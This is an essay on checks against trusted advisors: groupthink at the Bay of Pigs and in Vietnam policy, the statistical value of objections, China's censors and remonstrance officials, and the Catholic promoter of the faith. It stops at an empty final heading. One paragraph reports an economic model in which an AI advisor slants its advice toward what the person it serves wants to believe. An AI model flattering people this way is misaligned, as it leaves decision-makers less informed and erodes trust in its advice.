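# Devil's Advocates, Red Teams and Competing Advisors as Checks on Trusted Counsel

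## What a check on an advisor has to do

Leaders make many of their most important decisions on advice they cannot verify. A president considering an invasion cannot count the enemy's aircraft, and a finance minister cannot rebuild the model behind a forecast. Both depend on what their advisors tell them and what they leave out. Rulers, churches and intelligence services have therefore appointed people to object, hoping they would challenge bad plans before anyone carried them out.

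The same problem now arises with AI, because heads of government have begun to consult chatbots. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026) relayed reports that Donald Trump, at a meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025, asked Musk's chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react to the capture of their president, Nicolás Maduro. There is no evidence that the chatbot determined the later operation. A leader can rarely verify such an answer alone, but can easily ask another company's chatbot the same question.

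### Capture and groupthink

Capture occurs when one advisor controls what a decision-maker believes or considers, so that the decisions follow the advisor's aims or errors. It can happen without anyone planning it, as long as every report passes through one advisor or the leader has stopped asking anyone else.

A leader with a dozen advisors can do just as badly if they all agree too soon. In *Groupthink*, the psychologist Irving Janis used the word for close groups whose members suppress their doubts to preserve unity, so that the wish to agree overrides a realistic look at the alternatives. His best-known case is the Bay of Pigs. According to ADST (2017), an American diplomatic history association, about 1,400 Cuban exiles trained and armed by the CIA landed on Cuba's south coast in April 1961 to overthrow Fidel Castro. The invasion was a fiasco, and President John F. Kennedy later said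 in The American Presidency Project's *Television and Radio Interview* (1962) that the executive branch's advice to him had been unanimous and wrong.

Kennedy's meetings showed some of both failures. He let the CIA's representatives dominate the discussion and rebut each doubt before anyone else could take it up. His other advisors never questioned the CIA planners about three false assumptions: that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in a surprise attack, that a small brigade could hold a beachhead against Castro's army, and that Castro could not put down uprisings in support of the exiles. Arthur Schlesinger had sent Kennedy a memorandum with strong objections but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. When Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, heard of this opposition, he told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind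 and that he should not push his objections further. Janis used the term "mindguards" for people who, like Robert Kennedy here, protect a leader from information that might disturb the consensus.

Janis's account of how doubts disappeared in 1961 is detailed and convincing, but his claim that close-knit groups are the ones in most danger has weaker support. He compared these failures with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, in which nearly the same men used a different procedure and did well. But he chose his cases knowing how they had ended, and other things had changed besides the procedure. Kennedy himself thought that time was important. About 15 people had argued for five or six days and often changed their views, and he doubted that they would have chosen as prudently in the first 24 hours. Tests on other cases give mixed results. Simply Psychology, a reference site, describes an analysis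 of the Challenger space shuttle disaster that found several symptoms of groupthink but not the close-knit group that Janis's model predicts.

### Honest error and deliberate misleading

Groupthink, as Janis described it, is unintentional, and the group's members come to believe in the plan. A misleading advisor knowingly gives false or slanted advice, but outsiders can find it hard to tell the two apart. Townsend Hoopes, a senior Air Force official under President Lyndon Johnson, charged that Johnson's advisor Walt Rostow picked favorable scraps out of new reports on the Vietnam War and, when necessary, invented plausible forecasts. Janis treated this as rationalization, which can mislead the advisor himself as well as the president.

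A check's good record against honest mistakes is weak evidence that it will work against deception. An honestly mistaken advisor has no reason to hide evidence of the mistake, so a critic who reads the same files has a fair chance of finding it. A misleading advisor chooses which files the critic gets, and one who also knows the critic's habits can put falsehoods where the critic seldom looks.

### The kinds of check

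A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the objection. The title comes from the Catholic Church's process for making saints. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan or assessment, often by reasoning as the opponent would. In competitive analysis, two teams receive the same evidence and write separate assessments. A protected dissent channel lets officials send an objection to the top without going through their superiors or being punished for it. An honest broker is an official who brings all serious options and objections to the decision-maker without pushing their own policy. Rival advisors are counselors with different views or interests whom a leader consults on the same question.

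Some of these arrangements depend on sincere dissent, meaning objections from people who believe them. A dissent channel is useless without it, but a devil's advocate can do the job without believing the objection. That may be a weakness. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth argues, in an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, that a role-played objection does not make people rethink as a real one does.

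Janis wanted leaders to use several checks at once. He recommended a devil's advocate at every meeting that weighs policy alternatives, outside groups working on the same question under different leaders, and a "second-chance" meeting at which everyone states their remaining doubts before the final choice. He acknowledged that open debate takes time that a crisis may not allow and can leave people feeling angry or rejected, and that outside groups make leaks more likely.

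Adding an advisor can also change what the first one is willing to say. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult one or two advisors. One shares the leader's politics but knows less, or knows things the leader may hear anyway. The other is better informed but more biased. As the informed advisor's bias grows, the leader may do better to drop the like-minded advisor, because this keeps the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader replaces the informed advisor. The model assumes idealized, calculating people, but it suggests that a second opinion can do harm.

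### Four steps from evidence to decision

Whatever its form, a check prevents a bad decision only if four things happen:

1. The critic sees the evidence behind the advice.
2. The critic reaches a different view.
3. The decision-maker hears the objection.
4. The decision-maker changes the decision when the objection is right.

A failure at any step defeats the check. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps succeeds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have succeeded. Although each step usually works, the check then corrects only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%, of bad decisions.

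American policy on Vietnam in the 1960s shows nearly every sort of failure. Thomson, who worked on East Asia at the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described these failures in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968). The more sensitive an issue became, the more completely senior generalists shut out the specialists, and in a crisis they considered some briefing papers too sensitive for the specialists to review.

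Access alone would not have produced a different view everywhere. The State Department's Bureau of Far Eastern Affairs had lost its best China experts in the anti-communist purges of the 1950s, and most of those who remained held to a single policy line, so they might have read every cable without objecting.

The third step failed in both Saigon and Washington. Frederick Nolting, the ambassador in Saigon, refused to approve candid cables about the strength of the Viet Cong and the weakness of the South Vietnamese government. Before the Bay of Pigs, according to Janis, Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not tell Kennedy's group about the strong objections of three officials outside it, including his own intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman.

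Even a critic who is heard may change nothing. Kennedy invited Senator J. William Fulbright to put his misgivings about the Cuban invasion to the group, but when Fulbright finished, the president moved to the next item without asking for reactions. Under Johnson, this became routine. When George Ball, the undersecretary of state, began to express doubts about Vietnam, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate and asked him to speak from time to time. Ball presumably felt that he had fought for what was right, the others felt that they had given his side a full hearing, and the escalation went on. Thomson called this the domestication of dissenters. He allowed that things might have gone wrong faster if Ball had kept quiet, though nobody can test that.

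The six kinds of check cover different steps. Competitive analysis is strongest on the first two, because both teams get the evidence and neither has to agree with the other. A dissent channel and an honest broker mainly secure the third. The fourth is always up to the decision-maker, and no procedure for producing objections can guarantee it. A leader who gave way to every objection would abandon good plans along with bad ones, so how often critics win is a poor measure of whether a check works.

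### The signal value of an objection

An objection may give a decision-maker an argument to examine, and the fact that the critic objected may itself be evidence that something is wrong. That evidence matters most to someone who cannot judge the argument.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 assessments are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The critic then objects to 80 wrong assessments and 180 right ones. An objection therefore raises the chance that an assessment is wrong from 10% to about 31% (80 in 260). Of the 740 assessments the critic lets pass, only 20 are wrong, so the absence of an objection lowers that chance to under 3%.

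| Critic | Objections per 1,000 assessments | Wrong assessments among them | Chance of error after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to 80% of wrong and 20% of right assessments | 260 | 80 | about 31% |
| Objects to everything | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |

How much an objection changes the chance of error depends on how often the critic objects to wrong assessments compared with right ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds of error after an objection equal the odds before it multiplied by the ratio of those two rates. Suppose 10% of an advisor's assessments are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. The ratio is 4, so an objection raises the odds of error from 1:9 to 4:9, or from 10% to about 31%. A critic who objects to everything has a ratio of 1, as does one who objects to half of all assessments by tossing a coin, so their objections leave the chance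 of error at 10%.

Even the good critic in this example is wrong in 180 of 260 objections. An objection is therefore a reason to review an assessment, but seldom enough to reverse it. Objections are still a good guide to which assessments to review. If a careful review always uncovers an error, reviewing the 260 disputed assessments finds 80 of the 100 errors, while reviewing 260 at random finds about 26.

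Objections are less reliable when errors are rare. If only 1% of assessments are wrong and the critic is as good as before, an objection raises the chance of error to just under 4%. About 96 in 100 objections are false alarms, so a busy leader may well stop listening to a critic who is doing the job properly.

An assigned devil's advocate has a different problem. If the critic must oppose every proposal, the fact that the critic objected provides no information about the proposal. The arguments may still be excellent, and a question such as "what if Castro's planes survive the first attack?" can send a president back to the planners. But the president then has to judge the answer, which was the original difficulty. One way to address this is to let the critic concede, or grade each objection by its strength, so that a strong objection is informative because the critic does not always make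 one.

A sincere critic's objection can also stop informing listeners if they come to treat it as a habit. Thomson repeats a story that Johnson used to greet his aide Bill Moyers, another doubter, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing." Moyers and Ball did not object to everything, but their colleagues had learned to expect their objections to the war.

Flattery also makes advice less informative. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) model an AI advisor that is better informed than the person it advises and is designed to value both accuracy and that person's perceived welfare. It has an incentive to tilt its advice toward what the person would like to believe. They show that a sophisticated listener can allow for the predictable part of the tilt but still learns less, because the advice varies less with the facts. In *Competence and advice*, Denisenko,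 Hafer and Landa (2024) find a related tension in a model of expert bureaucracies, where a leader may have to choose between more frequent advice and more informative advice.

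## China's censors and remonstrance officials

For more than two thousand years, Chinese emperors employed officials to criticize the rest of the government, and some also had a duty to criticize the emperor. Their main institution was the censorate. Hucker (1951), in *The Traditional Chinese Censorate and the New Peking Regime*, called it a unique and durable answer to the problem of controlling a government. Translators borrowed the English name from the Roman magistrates who supervised public morals, but it is misleading because the Chinese censors did not ban books.

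The critics could impeach an official, which meant accusing him of misconduct and asking the emperor to act against him. They could also remonstrate with the emperor about his own conduct or policy. An emperor stood to gain from a sound impeachment, because it might rid him of someone who was deceiving him. When critics remonstrated, however, he had to judge whether criticism of himself was right.

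### The offices from Tang to Qing

Censors and remonstrance officials were separate for much of Chinese history, but later dynasties merged their roles, as Guy (2021) explains in *Heard on the Wind*. Under the Tang (618–907), the censorate watched the bureaucracy, while remonstrance officials sat in the two bodies that drafted and reviewed the emperor's edicts. The Song (960–1279) set up a separate Remonstrance Bureau around 1020, which became important after 1032. The Ming (1368–1644) revived it for only two years, then divided the work between the Ming censorate, called the Chief Surveillance Office, and six Offices of Scrutiny. The Qing (1644–1912), a dynasty of Manchu conquerors, put the Offices of Scrutiny under the censorate in 1723 and reserved half of the censorate's senior posts for Manchus.

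Two censors-in-chief of the second-highest rank headed the Chief Surveillance Office, but most of its investigating censors were in the seventh of nine ranks. Rulers preferred junior men because they feared senior ones would care more about their positions than their principles. The censors did not take orders from their chiefs on whom to accuse. Their most powerful assignment was to tour a province as the emperor's representative. On these tours they could settle small matters on the spot but had to refer large ones to the throne.

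Each Office of Scrutiny watched one ministry. Its supervising secretaries were no more senior than the investigating censors, but they served close to the emperor and handled his papers. *明代监察系统内部监察制度析论* (Chen 陈, 2022), a study of how the Ming surveillance bodies checked one another, describes the secretaries' powers. They signed and issued edicts on minor matters and asked the emperor to confirm those on major ones. If they found a mistake, they could seal the edict and return it to him with their objections. They could also correct official papers on the way to the ministries, and the ministries had to take account of the corrections.

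In 1516, the Chief Surveillance Office reported on a general accused of abuses but left out what the supervising secretaries had written about the case. One of the secretaries accused the office of shielding the general. The emperor agreed that the omission deserved investigation, but pardoned it. Gu Yanwu, a seventeenth-century scholar, wrote that no ministry dared to defy the supervising secretaries. The emperor, however, could overrule them by insisting on an edict they had returned.

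### How an impeachment reached the emperor

Any Ming official could accuse a minister of breaking the law, but censors and supervising secretaries had a duty to do so. There were about 170 of these "speaking officials" in the 1620s (Dardess, 2002, *Blood and History in China*). An accuser could read the charges aloud at court in front of the accused or submit them to the throne in a sealed written memorial.

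Palace eunuchs, the castrated servants who ran the emperor's household, carried sealed memorials to him and often handled them on his behalf. He normally sent a memorial to the Grand Secretariat, a small group of senior ministers who drafted his reply. Once the palace released the memorial and the reply, the Capital Gazette circulated them and other officials could join the debate. A favorite with friends among the eunuchs or the grand secretaries could therefore learn of a charge early, influence the reply or keep the charge from the public.

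An accusation did harm before anyone had tested it, because an impeached official was supposed to stay away from his duties and offer to resign. In June 1624, a supervising secretary accepted a promotion while a rival's impeachment of him was unresolved. The chief grand secretary, Ye Xianggao, told him in person that he should have refused.

The accuser usually had no way to prove the charge. In 1623, the censor Zhou Zongjian alleged that a colleague had drawn up a list of some fifty enemies for the eunuch Wei Zhongxian. When the palace demanded facts, Zhou replied that he had no power to arrest or question anyone and that his duty was to report what he heard. The palace drafted an order for eighty strokes of the rod, but the Grand Secretariat persuaded it to impose a fine of three months' salary instead.

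No law gave Zhou that protection. Guy notes that emperors thought it bad form to dismiss censors but dismissed them when they saw reason to. A critic's safety depended on custom, his reputation and whether someone close to the emperor would plead for him.

### Criticizing the emperor

Wei Zheng (580–643) is the model of the remonstrance official. He had served the elder brother of Taizong, the second Tang emperor. Taizong killed that brother on his way to the throne in 626 but employed Wei anyway. Soon afterward, the court decided to conscript boys under eighteen if they were big enough, and Wei repeatedly refused to sign the order. Taizong was furious but gave in after hearing his reasons.

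In *Chinese emperors needed critics, just as world leaders do today*, Wee counts Taizong among the few emperors who listened to a remonstrance official. Many of the stories about Taizong and Wei Zheng come from a book that a court historian compiled decades later to instruct emperors, so they probably flatter both men. After Wei's death, Taizong came to suspect him of factional ties and had his memorial stone pulled down, then had it put back up after a failed campaign in Korea.

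Ming emperors were much more dangerous to criticize. The dynasty's founder asked for criticism in 1376, and one official objected to his harsh punishment of minor lapses. According to *Problems with the Imperial Institution*, the emperor had the man brought to the capital in chains and let him starve to death in prison. In 1519, another emperor had more than a hundred officials flogged for a kneeling protest, and eleven died.

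The best-known protest of this kind ended the Great Rites Controversy. The Jiajing emperor had inherited the throne from a childless cousin in 1521, at thirteen. Most officials wanted him to become, in ritual terms, the adopted son of his uncle, an earlier emperor, which would have made his parents his uncle and aunt. He refused for three years. In the summer of 1524, more than 200 officials knelt at a palace gate, wailing, and ignored his orders to leave. He jailed 134 of them and had about 180 officials flogged, at least sixteen of whom died. His father received imperial honors.

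Only the last of the four steps a check must complete failed here. The emperor had heard the objection many times and understood it. The size of the crowd did not make the objection more persuasive and may have made it less so, because the emperor was sixteen, had spent three years resisting his ministers, and had reason to see the crowd as a test of who ruled.

Hai Rui, a junior official in the Ministry of Revenue with no special duty to remonstrate, criticized the same emperor alone in 1566 and survived. In a memorial, he accused the emperor of neglecting government for decades while pursuing immortality through Daoist rites, and punned on the reign title to say that every household had been stripped bare. According to the official history of the Ming, the emperor threw the memorial to the floor and shouted for someone to seize Hai before he could escape. A eunuch answered that Hai had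 already bought his coffin and would not run. The emperor then picked up the memorial and reread it several times. He imprisoned Hai but never confirmed the death sentence, and the new government released Hai after the emperor died early in 1567.

Hai was clearly ready to die, which made it hard to accuse him of seeking advancement and may have saved him, but the emperor did not change his habits.

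### Attacking a favorite

Yang Jisheng, an official in the Ministry of War, accused the senior grand secretary, Yan Song, of ten crimes and five treacheries in 1553. One charge was that Yan had put an ally in charge of the office that received memorials, so that Yan read complaints before the emperor did. Yang also suggested that the emperor question two of his own sons about Yan, which allowed Yan to accuse him of trying to draw the princes into politics. The emperor had Yang flogged and jailed. In 1555, Yan added Yang's name to a list of prisoners awaiting execution in an unrelated case, and the emperor approved the list.

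Yan stayed in power until 1562, when the censor Zou Yinglong impeached Yan's son for corruption and blamed Yan for indulging him. The charges were narrower than Yang's, and the emperor had by then tired of Yan and preferred another grand secretary. He dismissed Yan, who died in disgrace.

The attack on Wei Zhongxian in 1624 is the best documented of these cases. Wei was the favorite eunuch of the young Tianqi emperor. His main opponents belonged to the Donglin, a network of officials with ties to an academy near Shanghai. They believed the dynasty could survive only through moral renewal. Yang Lian, one of their leaders and a vice censor-in-chief, had begun drafting an indictment of Wei at home two years earlier.

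Yang showed the draft of his memorial to the censor Huang Zunsu, who warned him that he had no allies inside the palace. Huang also told him to cut the rumors about palace women, because if the emperor could not confirm them, he would reject the well-founded charges too. Yang changed nothing. He planned to read the memorial aloud at a ceremony on July 14 to make sure the emperor heard it, but the palace canceled the ceremony. Yang feared that the palace would stop him if he waited, so he handed in the written text at a gate.

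In his memorial, Yang accused Wei of twenty-four crimes, including murder and usurping the powers of the Grand Secretariat. Dardess reports that Yang heard a story from inside the palace in which Wei knelt beside the emperor and lamented how faithful he had been to the emperor's dead mother, and the emperor told him to get up and go. The emperor may not have read the memorial at all. A grand secretary whom Yang had indirectly described as Wei's protégé had to draft the reply. The first reply, on July 16, merely forgave Wei and kept him in office.

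Two days later, the palace released the memorial with a second reply. It dealt only with the charges about the emperor's women and his unborn child, on the grounds that no one outside the palace could know about such things. Huang had foreseen this answer. When the emperor appeared in public on July 20, armed guards surrounded him and Yang kept silent.

About seventy officials then wrote in Yang's support, although the palace had forbidden it, and nobody wrote in Wei's defense. Ye, the chief grand secretary, thought Yang's memorial careless and feared an open break, so he sent the emperor a confidential note urging him to let Wei retire for the sake of calm. The emperor refused that as well. A more careful indictment might have done better, but the failure of Ye's note suggests that the emperor's attachment to Wei was a bigger obstacle than Yang's rhetoric.

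The reprisals began within days. On July 29, Wan Jing, an official in the Ministry of Works, complained that Wei was diverting palace funds to his own tomb. The palace ordered a hundred strokes, and Wan died. Over the next two years, Wei's side arrested and murdered twelve leading Donglin figures, including Yang, and a thirteenth drowned himself.

Yang had expected to lose. He reportedly said he did not want posterity to find that nobody had spoken up. Dardess argues that the Donglin radicals wanted above all to display moral sincerity, and that their refusal to compromise left their opponents with little choice but to fight. This argument explains Yang's disregard for tactics better than it explains the murders, since the emperor could have dismissed Yang and left him alive.

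Wei fell three years later, after the Tianqi emperor died in September 1627 and a successor with no attachment to Wei took the throne. A student submitted a list accusing Wei of ten crimes. The charges were no stronger than Yang's had been, but the new emperor had the list read aloud to Wei. By the end of the year Wei had been banished and had hanged himself.

An emperor could also invite censors to attack his own advisers. In the 1680s, the Kangxi emperor of the Qing came to suspect his leading grand secretary, Mingzhu, of selling appointments. Late in 1687, he announced that censors could again make accusations based on hearsay, since nobody who took a bribe would admit to it. Mingzhu objected that such accusations had brought chaos to the late Ming. Early in 1688, the censor Guo Xiu impeached both Mingzhu and Jin Fu, who managed the Yellow River works, and a year later he accused three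 scholars who tutored the emperor.

All five lost their posts but were back in office within one to six years. Guo had to retire in 1689, after a protégé of Mingzhu revealed that one of Guo's relatives had fought against the Manchu conquest, and he did not get another post until 1700. Guy argues that the emperor already knew much of what Guo reported and needed the abilities of the men Guo had accused.

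In all three cases in which an accuser brought down a favorite (Yan, Wei and Mingzhu), the emperor had already lost confidence in the favorite or had never trusted him. When the emperor still trusted the favorite, as in 1553 and 1624, the favorite destroyed his critics. Three successes are too few to prove a rule, and years of complaints may have helped change an emperor's mind, but the strength of the charges does not explain the outcomes well.

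### Taking over the critics

A favorite who survived an attack could make another attack less likely by controlling who served as a censor. Zhang Cong had risen by supporting the Jiajing emperor in the Great Rites Controversy, and the emperor later put him in charge of the Chief Surveillance Office. Reviews had just removed thirteen censors, but Zhang asked for another review, removed twelve more and issued seven rules to restrain the rest.

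Wei Zhongxian went further by gaining control of the censorate itself. In 1624, the censor-in-chief, Gao Panlong, impeached a censor named Cui Chengxiu for corruption. Cui turned to Wei for protection and became his adopted son. Gao drowned himself in 1626 as the police came for him. By 1627, Cui was censor-in-chief, and censors were among the officials who petitioned to build shrines in Wei's honor. The censorate kept its powers and procedures, but the emperor now learned mainly from its accusations which officials Wei disliked. In 1688, Guo Xiu similarly accused Mingzhu of controlling both the choice of censors and the cases they received.

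Critics could lose their independence without a purge. The Ming founder intended touring censors and provincial surveillance commissioners to watch each other, and in early records each group accuses the other. But the touring censors came to write the commissioners' performance reports. By the 1520s, according to a censor-in-chief of the time, provincial officials bowed until their heads touched their knees and waited daily at the censor's door. The court repeatedly ordered commissioners to report censors' misconduct, but Chen finds few cases in which they did.

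Reformers could also weaken the critics. In 1573, the chief grand secretary, Zhang Juzheng, set deadlines for official business. The Offices of Scrutiny checked whether the ministries met them, and the Grand Secretariat checked the Offices of Scrutiny. Chen considers this the most valuable measure of its kind because it made officials do their work. But it also made the supervising secretaries in the Offices of Scrutiny answerable to Zhang, whom they might need to accuse.

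### Restraint or instrument

Chen used the historian Zhang Zhi'an's lists of Ming impeachments to see who accused whom. Censors brought 357 cases, only 5 of them against officials of the Offices of Scrutiny. Supervising secretaries brought 287 cases, and more than a third (102) were against officials of the censorate system. Within the censorate, senior officials accused investigating censors 12 times, and the emperor punished the accused every time. Investigating censors accused their seniors 19 times, and the accused suffered direct punishment in 9 of those cases.

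Junior censors could therefore attack their own chiefs and sometimes win. But the lists cover only 644 cases in 276 years, or two to three a year, while some seventy officials wrote against Wei Zhongxian within days in 1624. The lists must be a small selection, probably weighted toward famous cases, so they are a poor guide to how often impeachment succeeded, and a punishment does not show that the charge was true.

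Hucker saw the censors as a real restraint. In a passage that Guy quotes, Hucker called them "spokesmen for the general will," meaning that they guarded inherited Confucian principles rather than serving the wishes of the emperor or a majority. The censors' willingness to risk flogging and death supports his view, as do favorites' efforts to control them.

Other evidence suggests that emperors used the censors for their own purposes. *明代言官承旨弹劾现象分析* (2023), a study of impeachments made at the emperor's request, traces the practice to the middle of the fifteenth century. Emperors asked censors to accuse particular men so that the punishment would follow the proper procedure. Chen concludes that the surveillance system existed to protect autocratic rule and decayed along with it. The Kangxi emperor's position on hearsay also changed with his needs. In 1679 he complained that censors used hearsay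 for private ends. He had just removed an earlier grand secretary and probably wanted to calm the accusations against that man's followers. Eight years later, when he had doubts about Mingzhu, he invited accusations based on hearsay.

Factions also used the censors. The impeachment that entangled the newly promoted supervising secretary in June 1624 grew out of quarrels over appointments, and the official who wrote it attacked the Donglin in their own language of good and evil men. Guy argues that such accusations paralyzed the late Ming court and helped bring down the dynasty. Mingzhu made the same argument in 1687, and it had some merit even though it clearly served his interests.

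These views can be reconciled. Emperors needed critics with some independence to report on officials, but such critics might also accuse someone the emperor wished to keep. The Kangxi emperor's invitation brought him the case against Mingzhu. It probably also encouraged Guo Xiu to accuse the scholars who read poetry and practiced calligraphy with the emperor, which is hard to explain if Guo was only carrying out the emperor's wishes.

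## The Catholic Church's devil's advocate and the reform of 1983

The Catholic Church created a permanent office for raising objections as part of its procedure for naming saints. Its holder was much safer than a Chinese censor, because the people he criticized were dead and the pope had appointed him to criticize them. His official title was promoter of the faith (*promotor fidei*), and "devil's advocate" was a popular nickname that the Church never adopted.

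The Church honors its saints in two stages. Beatification permits public veneration, usually within one region or religious order, and canonization extends it to the whole Church. Candidates are either martyrs, who were killed out of hatred for the faith, or confessors, who lived with exceptional virtue. The examination of a candidate is called a cause.

### The origins of the office

The people who start a cause want it to succeed, and often nobody has a reason to argue against it. Medieval church lawyers held that a fair judgment needed one party for the petition, one against it and an impartial judge. Gray (2015), in *The Evolution of the Promoter of the Faith in Causes of Beatification*, traces the promoter of the faith, or devil's advocate, to the *promotor fiscalis*, a church prosecutor who appeared in the thirteenth century so that judges would not have to bring the accusations they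 ruled on.

Pope Leo X used the title of promoter in a letter of 1519. Sixtus V founded the Congregation of Rites, the Vatican department that examined causes, in January 1588. Popular histories often credit him with creating the promoter's office in 1587, but the Congregation's founding document did not mention a promoter. For decades the prosecutor filled the role case by case. Urban VIII required written objections in 1630 and appointed the first permanent promoter, Antonio Cerri, in 1631.

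The promoter did not have to invent objections. In 1610, the official opposing the cause of Charles Borromeo, a former archbishop of Milan, declared that he had nothing to say against it.

The best-known promoter was Prospero Lambertini, who joined the office in 1708 and headed it from 1712 to 1728. Clement XI began to separate the office from the prosecutor's when he appointed Lambertini, because some thought it unseemly for the same man to punish criminals and examine saints. Lambertini later wrote a treatise on canonization that guided the Congregation for almost two centuries.

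In 1740, Lambertini became Pope Benedict XIV, and the next year he created a similar office for marriage cases. Judges had been granting annulments too easily, and when both spouses wanted one, nobody in court had a reason to oppose it. The new official, later called the defender of the bond, had to argue in every case that the marriage was valid.

### A cause under the 1917 Code

The Code of Canon Law of 1917 turned these customs into detailed rules. A cause began in the candidate's diocese, where the bishop set up a tribunal to find out whether the candidate had a genuine reputation for holiness. Catholics who knew anything against the candidate had to report it, and their letters went to a local promoter. He could call hostile witnesses, and he wrote the questions for every witness from a list of topics supplied by the postulator, who represented the candidate's supporters. The questions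 had to be neutral. The tribunal had to summon the promoter to the hearings but kept the postulator out so that he could not influence the testimony.

The record then went to Rome, where an advocate for the cause summarized the evidence and argued that it should proceed. One of the promoter general's deputies checked the summary against the original record. The promoter general wrote his objections, and the advocate replied in writing. The cardinals considered both documents and advised the pope, who decided whether to formally introduce the cause.

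If he did, Rome ordered a more detailed investigation. For a candidate who was not a martyr, it had to show that the person had practiced faith, hope, charity and the other main virtues to a heroic degree. The promoter general wrote new questions based on the objections already raised. He also appointed two deputies to watch the hearings, which were invalid unless at least one of them was present. They answered to him, not the local bishop, so they were less likely to be influenced by local enthusiasm.

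Once officials in Rome had ruled this investigation valid, there were three meetings on the candidate's merits. A cardinal, officials and expert consultants attended the first, the other cardinals joined for the second, and the third took place before the pope. At each meeting the promoter could raise new objections, drawing on the previous discussion, and the advocate could answer them. The pope then decided. Alleged miracles also needed proof. For a cure, experts had to say whether the patient had really recovered and whether natural laws could explain the recovery, and the promoter could dispute their answers.

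This procedure was strong on the first three of the four steps that a check must complete. The promoter helped gather the evidence, had time to form his own view, and presented his objections to the people who decided. He may not have believed all of his objections, and psychologists have since questioned whether role-played objections work as well as sincere ones. But he could call witnesses, which few people who play devil's advocate in a meeting can do.

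The promoter was expected to set out difficulties in every cause, so it mattered whether the advocate could answer them well. Molinari writes in the encyclopedia article *Devil's Advocate* that several causes that had looked very promising failed because nobody could answer the promoter satisfactorily. He mentions statistics but does not give them, so the share of causes that failed this way is unclear. He thinks the objections were even more useful in successful causes, because they forced supporters to study the candidate more thoroughly.

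The procedure was also slow, which could damage the evidence. The detailed investigation often began so long after the diocesan one that eyewitnesses had died.

### From trial to historical study

A trial based on witnesses was poorly suited to candidates who had been dead for centuries. In 1930, Pius XI set up a historical section in the Congregation of Rites, and during that decade the Church dropped the second investigation for ancient causes. In 1969, Paul VI combined the two investigations for recent causes and gave responsibility for saints to a new Congregation for the Causes of Saints. By then, many in the Church saw the 1917 Code as too legalistic.

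In *Divinus Perfectionis Magister*, John Paul II (1983) replaced most of what remained of the trial. He wrote that bishops had often asked for a simpler process and that progress in historical research required a better-equipped department. His main innovation was the relator, an official who studies a cause with an outside collaborator and writes the *positio*, the dossier on which the later votes are based. The relator must write a single account by the standards of critical history, whereas previously the advocate had written the case for a candidate and the promoter the case against.

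Historians review the dossier if the cause is ancient or otherwise needs it. Theologians then vote on it, followed by cardinals and bishops, and the pope decides.

John Paul II's 1983 constitution kept the promoter of the faith, or devil's advocate, although he is often said to have abolished the office. It provides that the Congregation "is to have one Promotor of the Faith or Prelate Theologian." The promoter chairs the theologians' meeting, votes in it and writes the report. He attends the meeting of cardinals and bishops as an expert without a vote. The cardinal in charge can appoint a separate promoter for a particular cause if it needs one. In the dioceses, an official called the promoter of justice took over many of the local promoter's tasks.

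Gray finds that since the 1983 reform, church law no longer explicitly requires either promoter to oppose a cause, and he argues that a contest between two sides is still useful. The promoter also votes with the theologians, which makes him partly a judge, whereas his predecessors only argued one side.

Alberto Royo Mejía, the promoter in 2024, described a more combative job. In Catholic World Report's *Meet the modern-day ‘devil’s advocate’ in the process of canonization* (2024), he compared himself to a prosecutor with a special duty to search for the truth. The article adds that he writes out every possible argument against a candidate. The constitution does not require this, but it does not forbid it, and practice may well go further than the law.

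Royo also said that a cause is already "very refined" when it reaches him, because the relator has dealt with its difficulties. This saves time but makes him dependent on the relator's work. Before the reform, the promoter wrote the questions for the witnesses, so he could pursue a suspicion while the evidence was still coming in. A promoter who starts from a finished dossier is less likely to notice what is missing from it. But unlike the advocate in the old system, the relator does not represent the candidate's supporters, so he has less reason to leave things out.

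### The rise in numbers

John Paul II canonized 482 people and beatified 1,338, though counts vary slightly, and *John Paul II's Canonisation Policy* (Ciciliot, 2018) gives 1,342 beatifications. *Martyrs and Confessors* (McCleary and Barro, 2022) counts martyrs and confessors separately, and its figures make it much less convincing that the numbers rose because he had weakened the devil's advocate.

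| Period | Confessors beatified | Martyrs beatified | Confessors canonized | Martyrs canonized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 (mostly from 1588) | 108 | 872 | 64 | 18 |
| 1801–1900 | 56 | 474 | 42 | 49 |
| 1901 to John Paul II's election in 1978 | 123 | 737 | 88 | 86 |
| John Paul II (1978–2005) | 312 | 1,034 | 81 | 403 |
| Benedict XVI (2005–2013) | 95 | 774 | 42 | 2 |
| Francis (2013 to early 2022) | 78 | 1,322 | 50 | 849 |

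By this count, John Paul II canonized 484 people, more than all the earlier popes in the table combined (347). He beatified 1,346, fewer than their combined total of 2,370.

His canonizations are a poor measure of the reform's effect. Three groups of martyrs, from Korea, Vietnam and the Boxer Rebellion in China, account for 304 of the 484. Earlier popes had beatified all the Vietnamese and Boxer martyrs by 1955, so these candidates had already passed one examination under the old rules. A single event accounts for even more of Francis's total, since 813 of the 849 martyrs he canonized died in the Ottoman attack on Otranto in 1480.

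Of the 3,130 martyrs whom John Paul II, Benedict and Francis beatified, 2,053 died in the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s. Paul VI had ordered that these causes wait until fifty years after the deaths, and the first beatifications came in 1987. Excluding the Spanish martyrs, John Paul II beatified about 21 martyrs a year, compared with just under 10 a year from 1901 to his election.

Beatifications of confessors give the fairest comparison. They rose from 0.6 a year in the nineteenth century to 1.6 a year between 1901 and 1978, then to about 12 a year under John Paul II and Benedict. McCleary and Barro put the rate under Francis at 10 a year, but their count covers nearly nine years of his papacy, so the rate is about 9. Leo XIV, elected in May 2025, canonized nine people in his first six months, but that period is too short for a useful comparison.

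### Why the numbers rose

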